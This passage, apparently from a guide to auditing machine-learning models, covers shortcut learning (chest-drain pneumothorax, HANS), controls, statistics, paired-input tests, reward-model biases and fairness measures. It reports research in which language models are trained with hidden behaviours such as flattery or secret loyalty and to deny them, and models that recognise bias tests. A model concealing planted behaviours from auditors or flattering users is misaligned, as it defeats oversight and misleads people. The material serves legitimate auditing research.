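Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. Because the drain is inserted after the diagnosis, it should not be used to make the diagnosis. Patients who already have a drain also least need an alert, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

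The model was a standard image classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. This means it ranked a case below a negative image in 6% of pairs when the case had a drain and 23% when it did not. When the model flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. This last comparison is less informative, because flags for a rarer kind of case are more often false even when the model recognises both kinds equally well.

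The gap in AUC doesn't prove that the model was responding to the drain. Large collapses are easier to see and more likely to get a drain (although a working drain also shrinks them), so splitting only the positive cases cannot separate the effect of the drain from that of collapse size. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in two chest X-ray datasets, its classifiers were consistently more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, including in patients who did not have the condition. Collapse size cannot explain the higher scores in those patients.

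ChestX-ray14 took its labels from radiology reports, and some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. A model could therefore be scored as correct for detecting a pneumothorax that had largely gone. For this reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated its main experiment on another pneumothorax dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each case. It tested much newer models that handle both images and text, and their overall accuracy still concealed failures on particular findings. The study split its results by finding and not by whether a drain was present, so it doesn't show whether the newer models share the old shortcut.

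### The HANS test of language inference

Testers of text models can write their own cases, which gives them far more control. In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could reach that answer from the meaning of the sentences, or from the fact that every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

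McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started by counting how well such shortcuts would work on MNLI, a training set of 392,702 sentence pairs:

| Rule for answering "entailment" | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All words of the hypothesis appear in the premise (overlap) | 2,158 | 261 |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | 1,274 | 72 |
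| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the rows below it. The overlap rule is right 89% of the time when it applies, but it applies to only 0.6% of the pairs. An ordinary test set of 10,000 similar pairs would contain about seven cases that contradict it, too few for a reliable measurement.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. For each rule, half the pairs are entailments, as the rule predicts, and half are not. For instance, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". They chose words that made both sentences plausible, because a model might otherwise reject a hypothesis just for being odd. When an item depended on how a verb can be used, they kept only verbs that appeared in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant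 construction, so that models would not fail just because they had not seen a usage before.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports results for four models trained on MNLI. The best, Google's BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it correctly labeled at least 95% of the entailment cases for every rule. On the non-entailment cases, it scored 16% for overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent, where guessing would give 50%.

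Both the entailments and the non-entailments are necessary. A model that called everything an entailment would get 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, for 50% overall. BERT's score on MNLI shows that it did not do this, so its errors on HANS suggest that it was relying on the overlap between sentences. Crowd workers did not find the non-entailments harder. They got 77% of them right, compared with 75% of the entailments, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

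McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra pairs built on the same templates, and its accuracy rose to about 100% in all six cells. BERT could evidently learn the distinctions, but MNLI contained few examples that required them. When the researchers left some templates out of the extra data, BERT did well on some of the omitted templates but still failed completely on others, such as passive sentences.

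These results describe models from 2019, and even for BERT they depend on the training procedure. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that going through the training data more than ten times, instead of the usual three, significantly improves BERT's performance on HANS. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT again and got 52% overall, compared with 74% for RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more extensive pretraining.

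Larger chat models did better, but unevenly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave several of them samples from HANS without any worked examples. The table compares two of them with the original BERT:

| Model | Entailments (lowest to highest of the three rules) | Non-entailments: overlap | Non-entailments: subsequence | Non-entailments: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
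| BERT, 2019 | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 96–100% | 42% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 96–97% | 100% | 74% | 80% |

GPT-4 clearly no longer relied on the overlap rule, but it still showed some weakness on the other two. Results also depend on how testers write the prompt. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt and much better with even one. They also found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data of two models they had trained themselves, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain those models' results.

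A model can also get a lopsided score because it tends to favour one answer. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, called every HANS pair an entailment when the prompt included three worked examples. It also scored only 36% on ordinary MNLI pairs, which is about chance, so it is hard to tell whether it was using overlap at all. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrects for this tendency before scoring. With all nouns removed from MNLI items, one model appeared to keep 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction.

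HANS is still in use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports accuracy on the non-entailment half and on the worst of the six cells, which is sensible because the average can be fairly high even when accuracy in one cell is close to zero. In one prompt-based setup in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored about 92% on MNLI, 99% on the HANS entailments, and 42% on the HANS non-entailments.

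A high score on HANS would not show that a model avoids every shortcut of this kind either. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested inference with phrases that share their grammar but differ in meaning. People's accuracy dropped from 90% on an easier test of the same constructions to 83% on this one, while GPT-4o's dropped from 88% to 58% and OpenAI o1's from 90% to 46%.

### Negative and positive controls

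The test can also be flawed. A negative control checks for this by repeating the test with an attribute that should make no difference. For example, the hospital could sort its malignant test images by whether the file number is odd or even. A large gap in results between those groups would suggest a mistake in the analysis or too few images.

Random groups of the same sizes as the real ones are even more useful, because they show how large a gap chance alone produces. In the example above, the model detected 34 of 40 malignant lesions. About one in five random divisions of those 40 into groups of 24 and 16 gives a gap at least as large as the observed 17 points, so the hospital's alarming result could easily have arisen by chance.

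Ravuru and Srivastava ran a negative control on their whole procedure, which finds wording that tends to accompany a label, has a language model remove that wording while keeping the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. They applied it to film reviews, where words like "terrible" predict a negative label, but only because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. If an edit keeps the opinion, the output should barely change. The procedure could test 13 such features in two datasets and correctly reported that the classifier was exploiting none of them. This check covered one type of model and one training run.

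A positive control is a model deliberately trained to have the bias. Testers run the same test on it to check whether the test can detect the bias. The hospital could train a classifier on images in which every malignant lesion has a ruler and no benign one does. If that classifier passes the ruler test, the test is too weak. The watermarked models that Drenkow and colleagues use to calibrate utility could serve the same purpose.

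Positive controls are most needed when a test finds nothing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58.0% with the most effective additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied text fragments for the tested model to continue.

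A clean report from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour of this sort. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has one, a clean report at the 35.5% detection rate would lower that estimate only to about 39%, even if the audit never raised a false alarm.

The planted bias should also resemble the suspected one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained clinical language models to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively, or to give Asian patients lower doses. They checked each model on medical questions with and without the patient characteristic, because a model that always chose the low dose would not have the intended bias. An auditing agent then examined 163 of these models and recovered the race bias most often, followed by gender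 and then age. A hospital that had validated its audit only on the race bias would therefore be overconfident in a clean result for age.

Planting a bias can damage a model in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning directly on the biased answers reduced medical accuracy considerably more than training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A damaged model is a poor control because the audit may give different results on an undamaged one.

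### Many comparisons and thin cells

A team that tests 40 harmless attributes at the usual 5% significance level should expect two false alarms, and if the tests are independent it has an 87% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps false alarms rare but misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts that result and all those before it as findings. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, with the other five above 0.05. Five would count without a correction, and only the first would count with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg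 keeps three, because 0.012 is the last p-value within its limit (3 × 0.005 = 0.015).

Ravuru and Srivastava use this procedure to search for skews, then require each finding to hold up in a second part of the data. They examine the model only after that, starting with cases where the wording is present but the label contradicts it. For the hospital, those would be benign lesions with a ruler, compared with benign lesions without one. One pattern in MNLI that held up statistically was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa met the program's criterion for relying on it.

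Combining attributes leaves fewer cases in each cell, and correcting for many tests doesn't fix that. Dividing the hospital's 200 test images by diagnosis and by whether a ruler is present gives four cells. Dividing them further by two sexes, three age bands and four clinics gives 96 cells, with an average of about two images each. The 16 malignant images without a ruler would be spread over 24 cells, so at least eight would be empty.

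Testing each attribute separately avoids this but can mislead when attributes are correlated. Suppose a model detects 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones, in men and women alike. If 80% of the men's cases are large and 40% of the women's are, it will detect 88% of the men's cases and 74% of the women's. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* addresses such differences by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group. Similarly matching the example's cases by size would remove the gap between men and women, which is appropriate when testing whether the model treats similar cases differently. The model would still miss more of the women's cases in practice, so the hospital needs the unmatched figures too. Which gaps count as unfair depends on the choice of fairness measure.

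Testers can also use a statistical model that estimates the effects of several attributes at once. This requires fewer cases than testing each combination of attributes separately, but it relies on assumptions about how the effects combine. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for related attributes when testing a model that examines patches of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but density affected false alarms.

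If the hospital has few cases, it does better to name two or three clinically important combinations in the specification and collect enough images for those. It can still look through the remaining cells for unexpected results, as long as it treats anything it finds there as a new suspicion and tests it on fresh images.

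## Tests that change one feature of the input

In a test set of real photographs, the ruler and the lesion are hard to separate, because clinicians choose which lesions to measure. Editing the photographs avoids this problem. In a paired-input test (also called a counterfactual input test), the tester takes an input, changes the audited feature, keeps everything else as similar as possible, and compares the model's two outputs. Winkler and colleagues ran such a test when they added scale bars to images of 130 lesions. The result is the average change in output:

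Effect = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of inputs, xᵢ is an original input, xᵢ′ is its edited version, and f is the model's output, such as a cancer score or a yes-or-no decision counted as 1 or 0.

Suppose the hospital digitally adds a ruler to 100 images of benign lesions. The model wrongly flags 8 of the original images and 20 of the edited ones. Thirteen lesions go from cleared to flagged and one goes the other way, so the error rate rises by 12 percentage points. If the ruler made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about once in 550 tests. The same error rates in two separate sets of 100 lesions would be weaker evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 70 tests. Pairing helps because it compares two images of the same lesion, which reduces the effect of some lesions being harder to classify than others.

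Testers should also report how many decisions switched in each direction. If a ruler moved 15 lesions above the threshold and 15 others below it, the average effect would be zero, even though 30 decisions had changed.

Language models often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a difference within a pair may not come from the edit. Running identical inputs twice measures this noise, but the difference between two runs is not directly comparable to the range across several groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, gave language models job, loan and medical profiles that were identical except for names suggesting one of six combinations of race and gender. In an earlier draft, they divided the range of scores across the six groups by the difference between two runs, got about 2.4, and took this for a substantial disparity. But the range of six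 random numbers is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so a model that ignored the names would have produced nearly the same ratio.

If the edit changes only the ruler, the formula gives the average causal effect of adding that ruler on this model's output for these images. It does not show where the behaviour came from. The effect may differ for other images. For example, erasing rulers from images that had them could give a different result from adding rulers to images that lacked them, because the two sets contain different lesions.

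### Rewriting a text twice

Pasting a ruler into a photograph is fairly easy, but changing the tone or length of a text means rewriting it. Testers usually use a language model for this, and it tends to tidy up other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these extra changes by having the model rewrite the text twice.

They demonstrated the method on film reviews scored by a reward model, which gives a text a number for its quality. They chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether the review starts with a vowel, so that they would know the right answer in advance. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, it corrected the typos too. One review scored −7.6 with its typos and −5.6 after the rewrite, so comparing those two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the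 score by two points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions, neither of which has typos, correctly shows no effect.

Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more and more negative as the team added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel on average if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute under test. Correcting typos can easily satisfy the first condition, but changing the length may not, because a rewriter could add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The two versions would then differ in content as well as length, even after a second rewrite.

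With this correction, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length in several leading reward models than they got by comparing naturally long and short answers. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Five features of chatbot answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test preference models, which score or rank answers as a person might. Developers train these models on preference data, which contain two answers to each question and record which one annotators chose. They can then use a preference model to help train a chatbot, by rewarding the answers that the model scores highly. If the model overrates long lists, the chatbot may learn to write them.

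After finding biases in the models, the team audited 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection for a possible source. Developers had used this collection to train all four reward models in the study. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

For the paired-input test, the team collected 100 questions for each of five features. Questions for the flattery test had to express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Questions for the vagueness test were about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. Three people compared the two rewritten versions, and the majority choice counted as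 the human preference.

The paper reports two measures. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model favours the version with the feature in pair i and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Then

Skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with people. A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them often. For example, if the model and people each favour the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs, but both favour it in only 30, they disagree on 40 pairs.

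The table shows the average skew of the four reward models and the corresponding figure for people:

| Feature | What the edit adds | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Wordier phrasing | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user | Somewhat below people | About 50% |
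| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much lower |

A skew of 50% is not a natural standard for a good model. The reward models favoured jargon in slightly less than half of the pairs, but that was more than twice as often as people did. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, so choosing at random would have matched people better. The length result is also compatible with the small effects that Reber and colleagues found. The models had only a moderate preference for longer answers, and much of the gap between them and people came from people's dislike of padding.

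The audit found a larger skew towards structure than towards jargon, but structure gave the least troubling result in the test. The reward models favoured structured answers, as the annotators had, but so did the people who judged the edited pairs, so miscalibration for structure was only 12.6%. The models and these judges disagreed far more about jargon, even though its skew in the audit was small. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two answers than when it is mixed with other qualities, as it is in the training data.

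For each of the five features, the team measured how strongly the difference in that feature between two answers correlated with the choice between them. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model tended to favour the features and people tended slightly to avoid them.

The study also tested three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judges. They chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

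The human votes are an unreliable standard for some of these features. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so some of the miscalibration on those features probably reflects noise in the votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the study's authors labelled those examples because the questions needed expertise.

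### Retraining the reward models on edited pairs

The team next tried to remove the biases. They took training examples in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, with the original chosen answer still marked as better. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 edited pairs, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples added.

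Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for individual features were uneven:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
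| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

After retraining, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The new training pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, which teaches a model to penalize the feature even where people like it. The explanation is plausible, but the intervals for both increases include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. The intervals may be too wide, because the calculation treats the results before and after retraining as separate samples although they come from the same questions.

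Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also worked fairly well. The skew towards length fell to 45.2% and the skew towards jargon to just over 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

This experiment shows that a small amount of added data can weaken a preference. Extra training might correct a bias whatever its source, so the result does not establish that the original data created the preference. Finding the source would take data ablation on the original training set.

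### When an edit changes too much

A paired-input test can mislead if the two inputs differ in more than the feature being tested. In the paper's example of lengthening, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day, so it adds advice as well as length. In an example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of points with headings. A reward model that scores lists higher might choose the vague answer for its layout. Double rewriting does not remove this kind of error, because each rewrite that makes an answer vague also adds headings.

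The paper's appendix prints the same prompt for removing structure as for removing flattery. This may be a copying mistake, but if the team used that prompt, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

Someone therefore has to read a sample of the pairs and check that each edit changed the intended feature and little else. Measuring the other audited features in both versions would also help. If the vague answers contained many more lists, for example, the tester could discard or rewrite those pairs.

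Published benchmarks can contain badly formed pairs too. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks made of paired sentences intended to reveal stereotypes in language models. They found that the benchmarks often left unclear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what counts as a stereotype.

A hypothetical stereotype benchmark might compare "The Norwegian engineer was late" with "The Somali woman was late" and record which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. The sentences differ in nationality, gender and occupation. Even if they differed only in nationality, the model might assign the first a higher probability just because "Norwegian" is more common in its training text. A higher probability for either sentence would therefore be weak evidence of a stereotype, and averaging over thousands of such pairs would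 not fix the problem.

### Names, dialects and other stand-ins

Some attributes are impossible to change alone. A tester cannot change an applicant's race without changing other parts of that person's life, so most studies change a signal of race instead, usually a name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces this design to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which employers responded to fictitious résumés at substantially different rates depending on the race the name suggested.

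Names also carry information about class. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research in which people associated a name less strongly with a race if highly educated mothers of that race often gave it to their children. A name can also suggest a region or a period of immigration. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their benchmark, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but their judgements of social status also differed by race. A gap between the groups could therefore be due to race, class or both.

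If a test changes only the name in a document, the rest of the text may also conflict with the new name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open-weight models which found that the prose of résumés still reveals demographic identity after the names are removed.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much measurements of racial bias depend on the way race is signalled. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling race by a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. A tester who used only one signal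 would have disagreed with the majority of signals about which race was favoured 32.4% of the time.

Part of the reason is that models do not always detect the signal. When asked to infer the user's race from the same prompts, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when the prompt stated their race explicitly, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% when it gave a name, depending on the list of names. OLMo2-7B never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did, apparently because it was responding to the wording itself. This result is not a clean measure of the effect of race, but it still matters because people who write in that dialect would receive different advice.

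Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each result separately. This is sensible, though it makes the test larger and its conclusion harder to summarize.

How a test presents its pairs can also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. When four copies of one application appeared together under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked openly what such a request was for, the models described it as a bias test 89% of the time.

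Showing identical applications side by side therefore reveals almost nothing. Vohra and Ravikiran also put the names on applications of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level. Only 2% of the models' open answers to this version identified the task as a bias test. The applicant listed first still gained 0.11 places on average, an advantage at least comparable to any they measured for race, so testers who ask for rankings should vary the order in which they list applicants.

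As a positive control, the team planted disparities in the rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero, so the models may still have small biases that the test could not detect.

### Do artificial sentences give realistic results?

Controlled pairs are often artificial, so a model might behave differently on the text it processes in use. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, checked this for tests that swap the names of politicians, countries and companies. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each task, with a placeholder for the name. Each sentence was meant to determine the correct label, whatever name was inserted. For example, if a country announces an ambitious plan and its funding claims then collapse under scrutiny, the correct label is "not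 credible" for any country.

The team gives each label a number, here 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible", and averages these using the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. If the model puts 10% on "credible", the score is 1.10. The team then compares this with the scores the same sentence gets when it names each of the other countries. If those average 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the country scores +1 for that sentence. Finally, the team averages the country's results over all the sentences in the task.

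The audit used 16 models, three languages and four kinds of prompt, and produced 1.9 billion data points. Sweden had the highest average score of any country, at +0.62, and North Korea the lowest, at −1.26. Politicians on the right and far right scored lower on average than those in the centre and on the left. Scores also varied by task, with Israel averaging +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on judging breaches of international law.

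These scores are relative, so they can make a small effect look large. In the worked example, a country one standard deviation above average still gets only a 10% chance of "credible", and the model would give the correct label anyway. This may partly explain why the audit found consistent patterns while Vohra and Ravikiran, who measured ratings and decisions, did not. Another possible reason is that training text contains far more about Sweden or North Korea than about an invented job applicant.

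The team repeated the name swaps in news reports, political tweets, financial text and the fact-checked claims in LIAR to check whether the artificial sentences were a fair substitute for natural ones. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the correlation between the scores from natural and artificial sentences ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. Names that scored well in one kind of text generally scored well in the other, which is good evidence that the patterns were not just a product of GPT-5.1's writing.

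However, Elbouanani and colleagues had edited the natural text, replacing the original name with a placeholder and, where necessary, using GPT-5.1 to remove details such as gender, place or a specific policy. Without these edits, many of the swaps would have made no sense, but the edits made the natural sentences more like the artificial ones. A high correlation also does not mean that the effects were equally large. The researchers caution that small changes in phrasing can alter the scores. They tested only short classification tasks, so the agreement may not extend to long documents or free writing.

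Their check also covered only one kind of edit, replacing one name with another. Tonneau and colleagues found that patterns across three lists of first names correlated at about 0.99, but those for dialect correlated with those for the other signals at only about 0.49. A test can therefore give stable results for one way of signalling an attribute but poorly predict the results for others.

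## Scoring the tests: fairness measures, biased labels and legal duties

A paired-input test is scored by the average change in the model's output. For a subgroup test, the hospital could compare how often the model flags each group, how often it makes mistakes in each, or how far doctors can trust its flags in each. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. In *It's complicated*, a study of fairness rules in European law, Meding (2025) warns of "fairness hacking", in which people pick whichever measure makes their model look fair. Testers can guard against this by choosing the measure before the test, based on what the audit found.

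### Three measures and why they conflict

In the formulas below, A is the patient's group (a or b), Y is the true label (1 for malignant, 0 for benign) and D is the model's decision (1 if it flags the lesion). P(D=1 | A=a) is the probability that the model flags a lesion, given that the patient belongs to group a.

Equal selection rates means that the model flags the same share of each group:

P(D=1 | A=a) = P(D=1 | A=b)

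Equal error rates means that the model detects the same share of malignant lesions in each group and wrongly flags the same share of benign ones:

P(D=1 | Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=1, A=b)

P(D=1 | Y=0, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=0, A=b)

Calibration within groups means that the same output is equally reliable in each group. If the model produces a score R, lesions with the same score should turn out to be malignant equally often:

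P(Y=1 | R, A=a) = P(Y=1 | R, A=b)

For a model that only flags or clears, R is simply the decision D.

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 200 lesions from patients aged 60 and over and 200 from younger patients. Cancer is four times as common in the older group:

| | 60 and over | Under 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 80 | 20 |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 64 | 16 |
| Benign lesions | 120 | 180 |
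| Benign lesions flagged | 12 | 18 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 17% |
| Share of malignant lesions detected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of benign lesions wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged lesions that are malignant | 84% | 47% |

The model has equal error rates, but it flags older patients more than twice as often, and its flags are much less reliable for younger patients. The reliability of a flag depends on the detection rate (TPR), the false-alarm rate (FPR) and the share of lesions that are malignant, known as the base rate (p):

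P(Y=1 | D=1) = TPR × p / [TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, the share of flags that are correct must differ between them, unless the model never raises a false alarm or never detects a true case. For flags to be as reliable for younger patients as for older ones, with 16 of the younger patients' 20 cancers still detected, the model could wrongly flag only three of the younger patients' benign lesions. Its false-alarm rates would then be 1.7% for younger patients and 10% for older ones. Equal selection rates would be worse still, because the model would have to flag either 76 younger patients, at least 56 of them wrongly, or only 34 older patients, missing at least 46 of their 80 cancers.

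A gap on one of these measures is therefore not always a fault in the model. Different measures also matter to different people. A patient with melanoma needs the model to detect it, while a dermatologist with a full clinic wants to know how many of the flagged patients have cancer.

### Matching the measure to the finding

If the audit found too few cases from some group, the tester should compare error rates between groups, using enough cases from each to make the comparison meaningful. Meding notes that a model can do worse on a small minority even when the dataset is perfectly representative.

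If the audit found a spurious association, the tester should compare cases that have the same label, with and without the attribute. Selection rates would be misleading. In the hospital's original images, lesions with a ruler were about four times as likely to be malignant, so a perfect model would flag them about four times as often, even if it ignored the rulers.

If the audit found harmful content, none of the three measures is much use, so the tester has to count how often the model produces such content.

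Some findings concern who got into the data. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders describe a fictional company with a reputation for not hiring women, so only strong female candidates apply. The company monitors its hiring figures and accepts men and women at the same rate. A model trained on its decisions learns to apply a higher standard to women, yet it selects men and women at equal rates. Its error rates might look equal too, because the test labels are the company's own past decisions.

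Comparing the applicants with the wider population would show that women were missing. A tester could detect the higher bar itself by comparing men and women with similar qualifications, or by changing only the applicant's apparent gender in a paired-input test.

### When the test labels share the skew

Error rates and calibration both depend on the true label, but testers often have only a recorded label, usually produced by the same process as the training labels. If that process was skewed, a model scores better on the test by reproducing the skew.

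The redness labels in SkinCon show how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the annotators marked redness less often on dark skin simply because they missed it. In 100 images of a disease on dark skin, 50 show redness but the annotators marked only 15. In 100 images on light skin, 50 show redness and the annotators marked all of them. One model copies the annotators exactly, and another recognises redness perfectly:

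| | Copies the annotators | Recognises redness perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dark skin, scored by the annotators' labels | 100% | 65% |
| Accuracy on dark skin, scored by the truth | 65% | 100% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate, light skin | 0% | 0% |
| Apparent false-alarm rate, dark skin | 0% | 41% |

The copying model gets a perfect score on a test of equal error rates, while the better model fails because the test counts 35 of its correct answers as false alarms. A larger test set would not correct this error and would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

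Selection rates don't use the labels, so they would show that the copying model marks redness in 50% of the light-skin images and 15% of the dark-skin ones. They can't show whether that gap comes from error or from a real difference between the patients.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The team studied the algorithm at one large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the extra-care programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme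 for patients who scored above the 55th.

The hospital wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Cost is easy to obtain from insurance claims, and sicker patients cost more on average. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
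| Average annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

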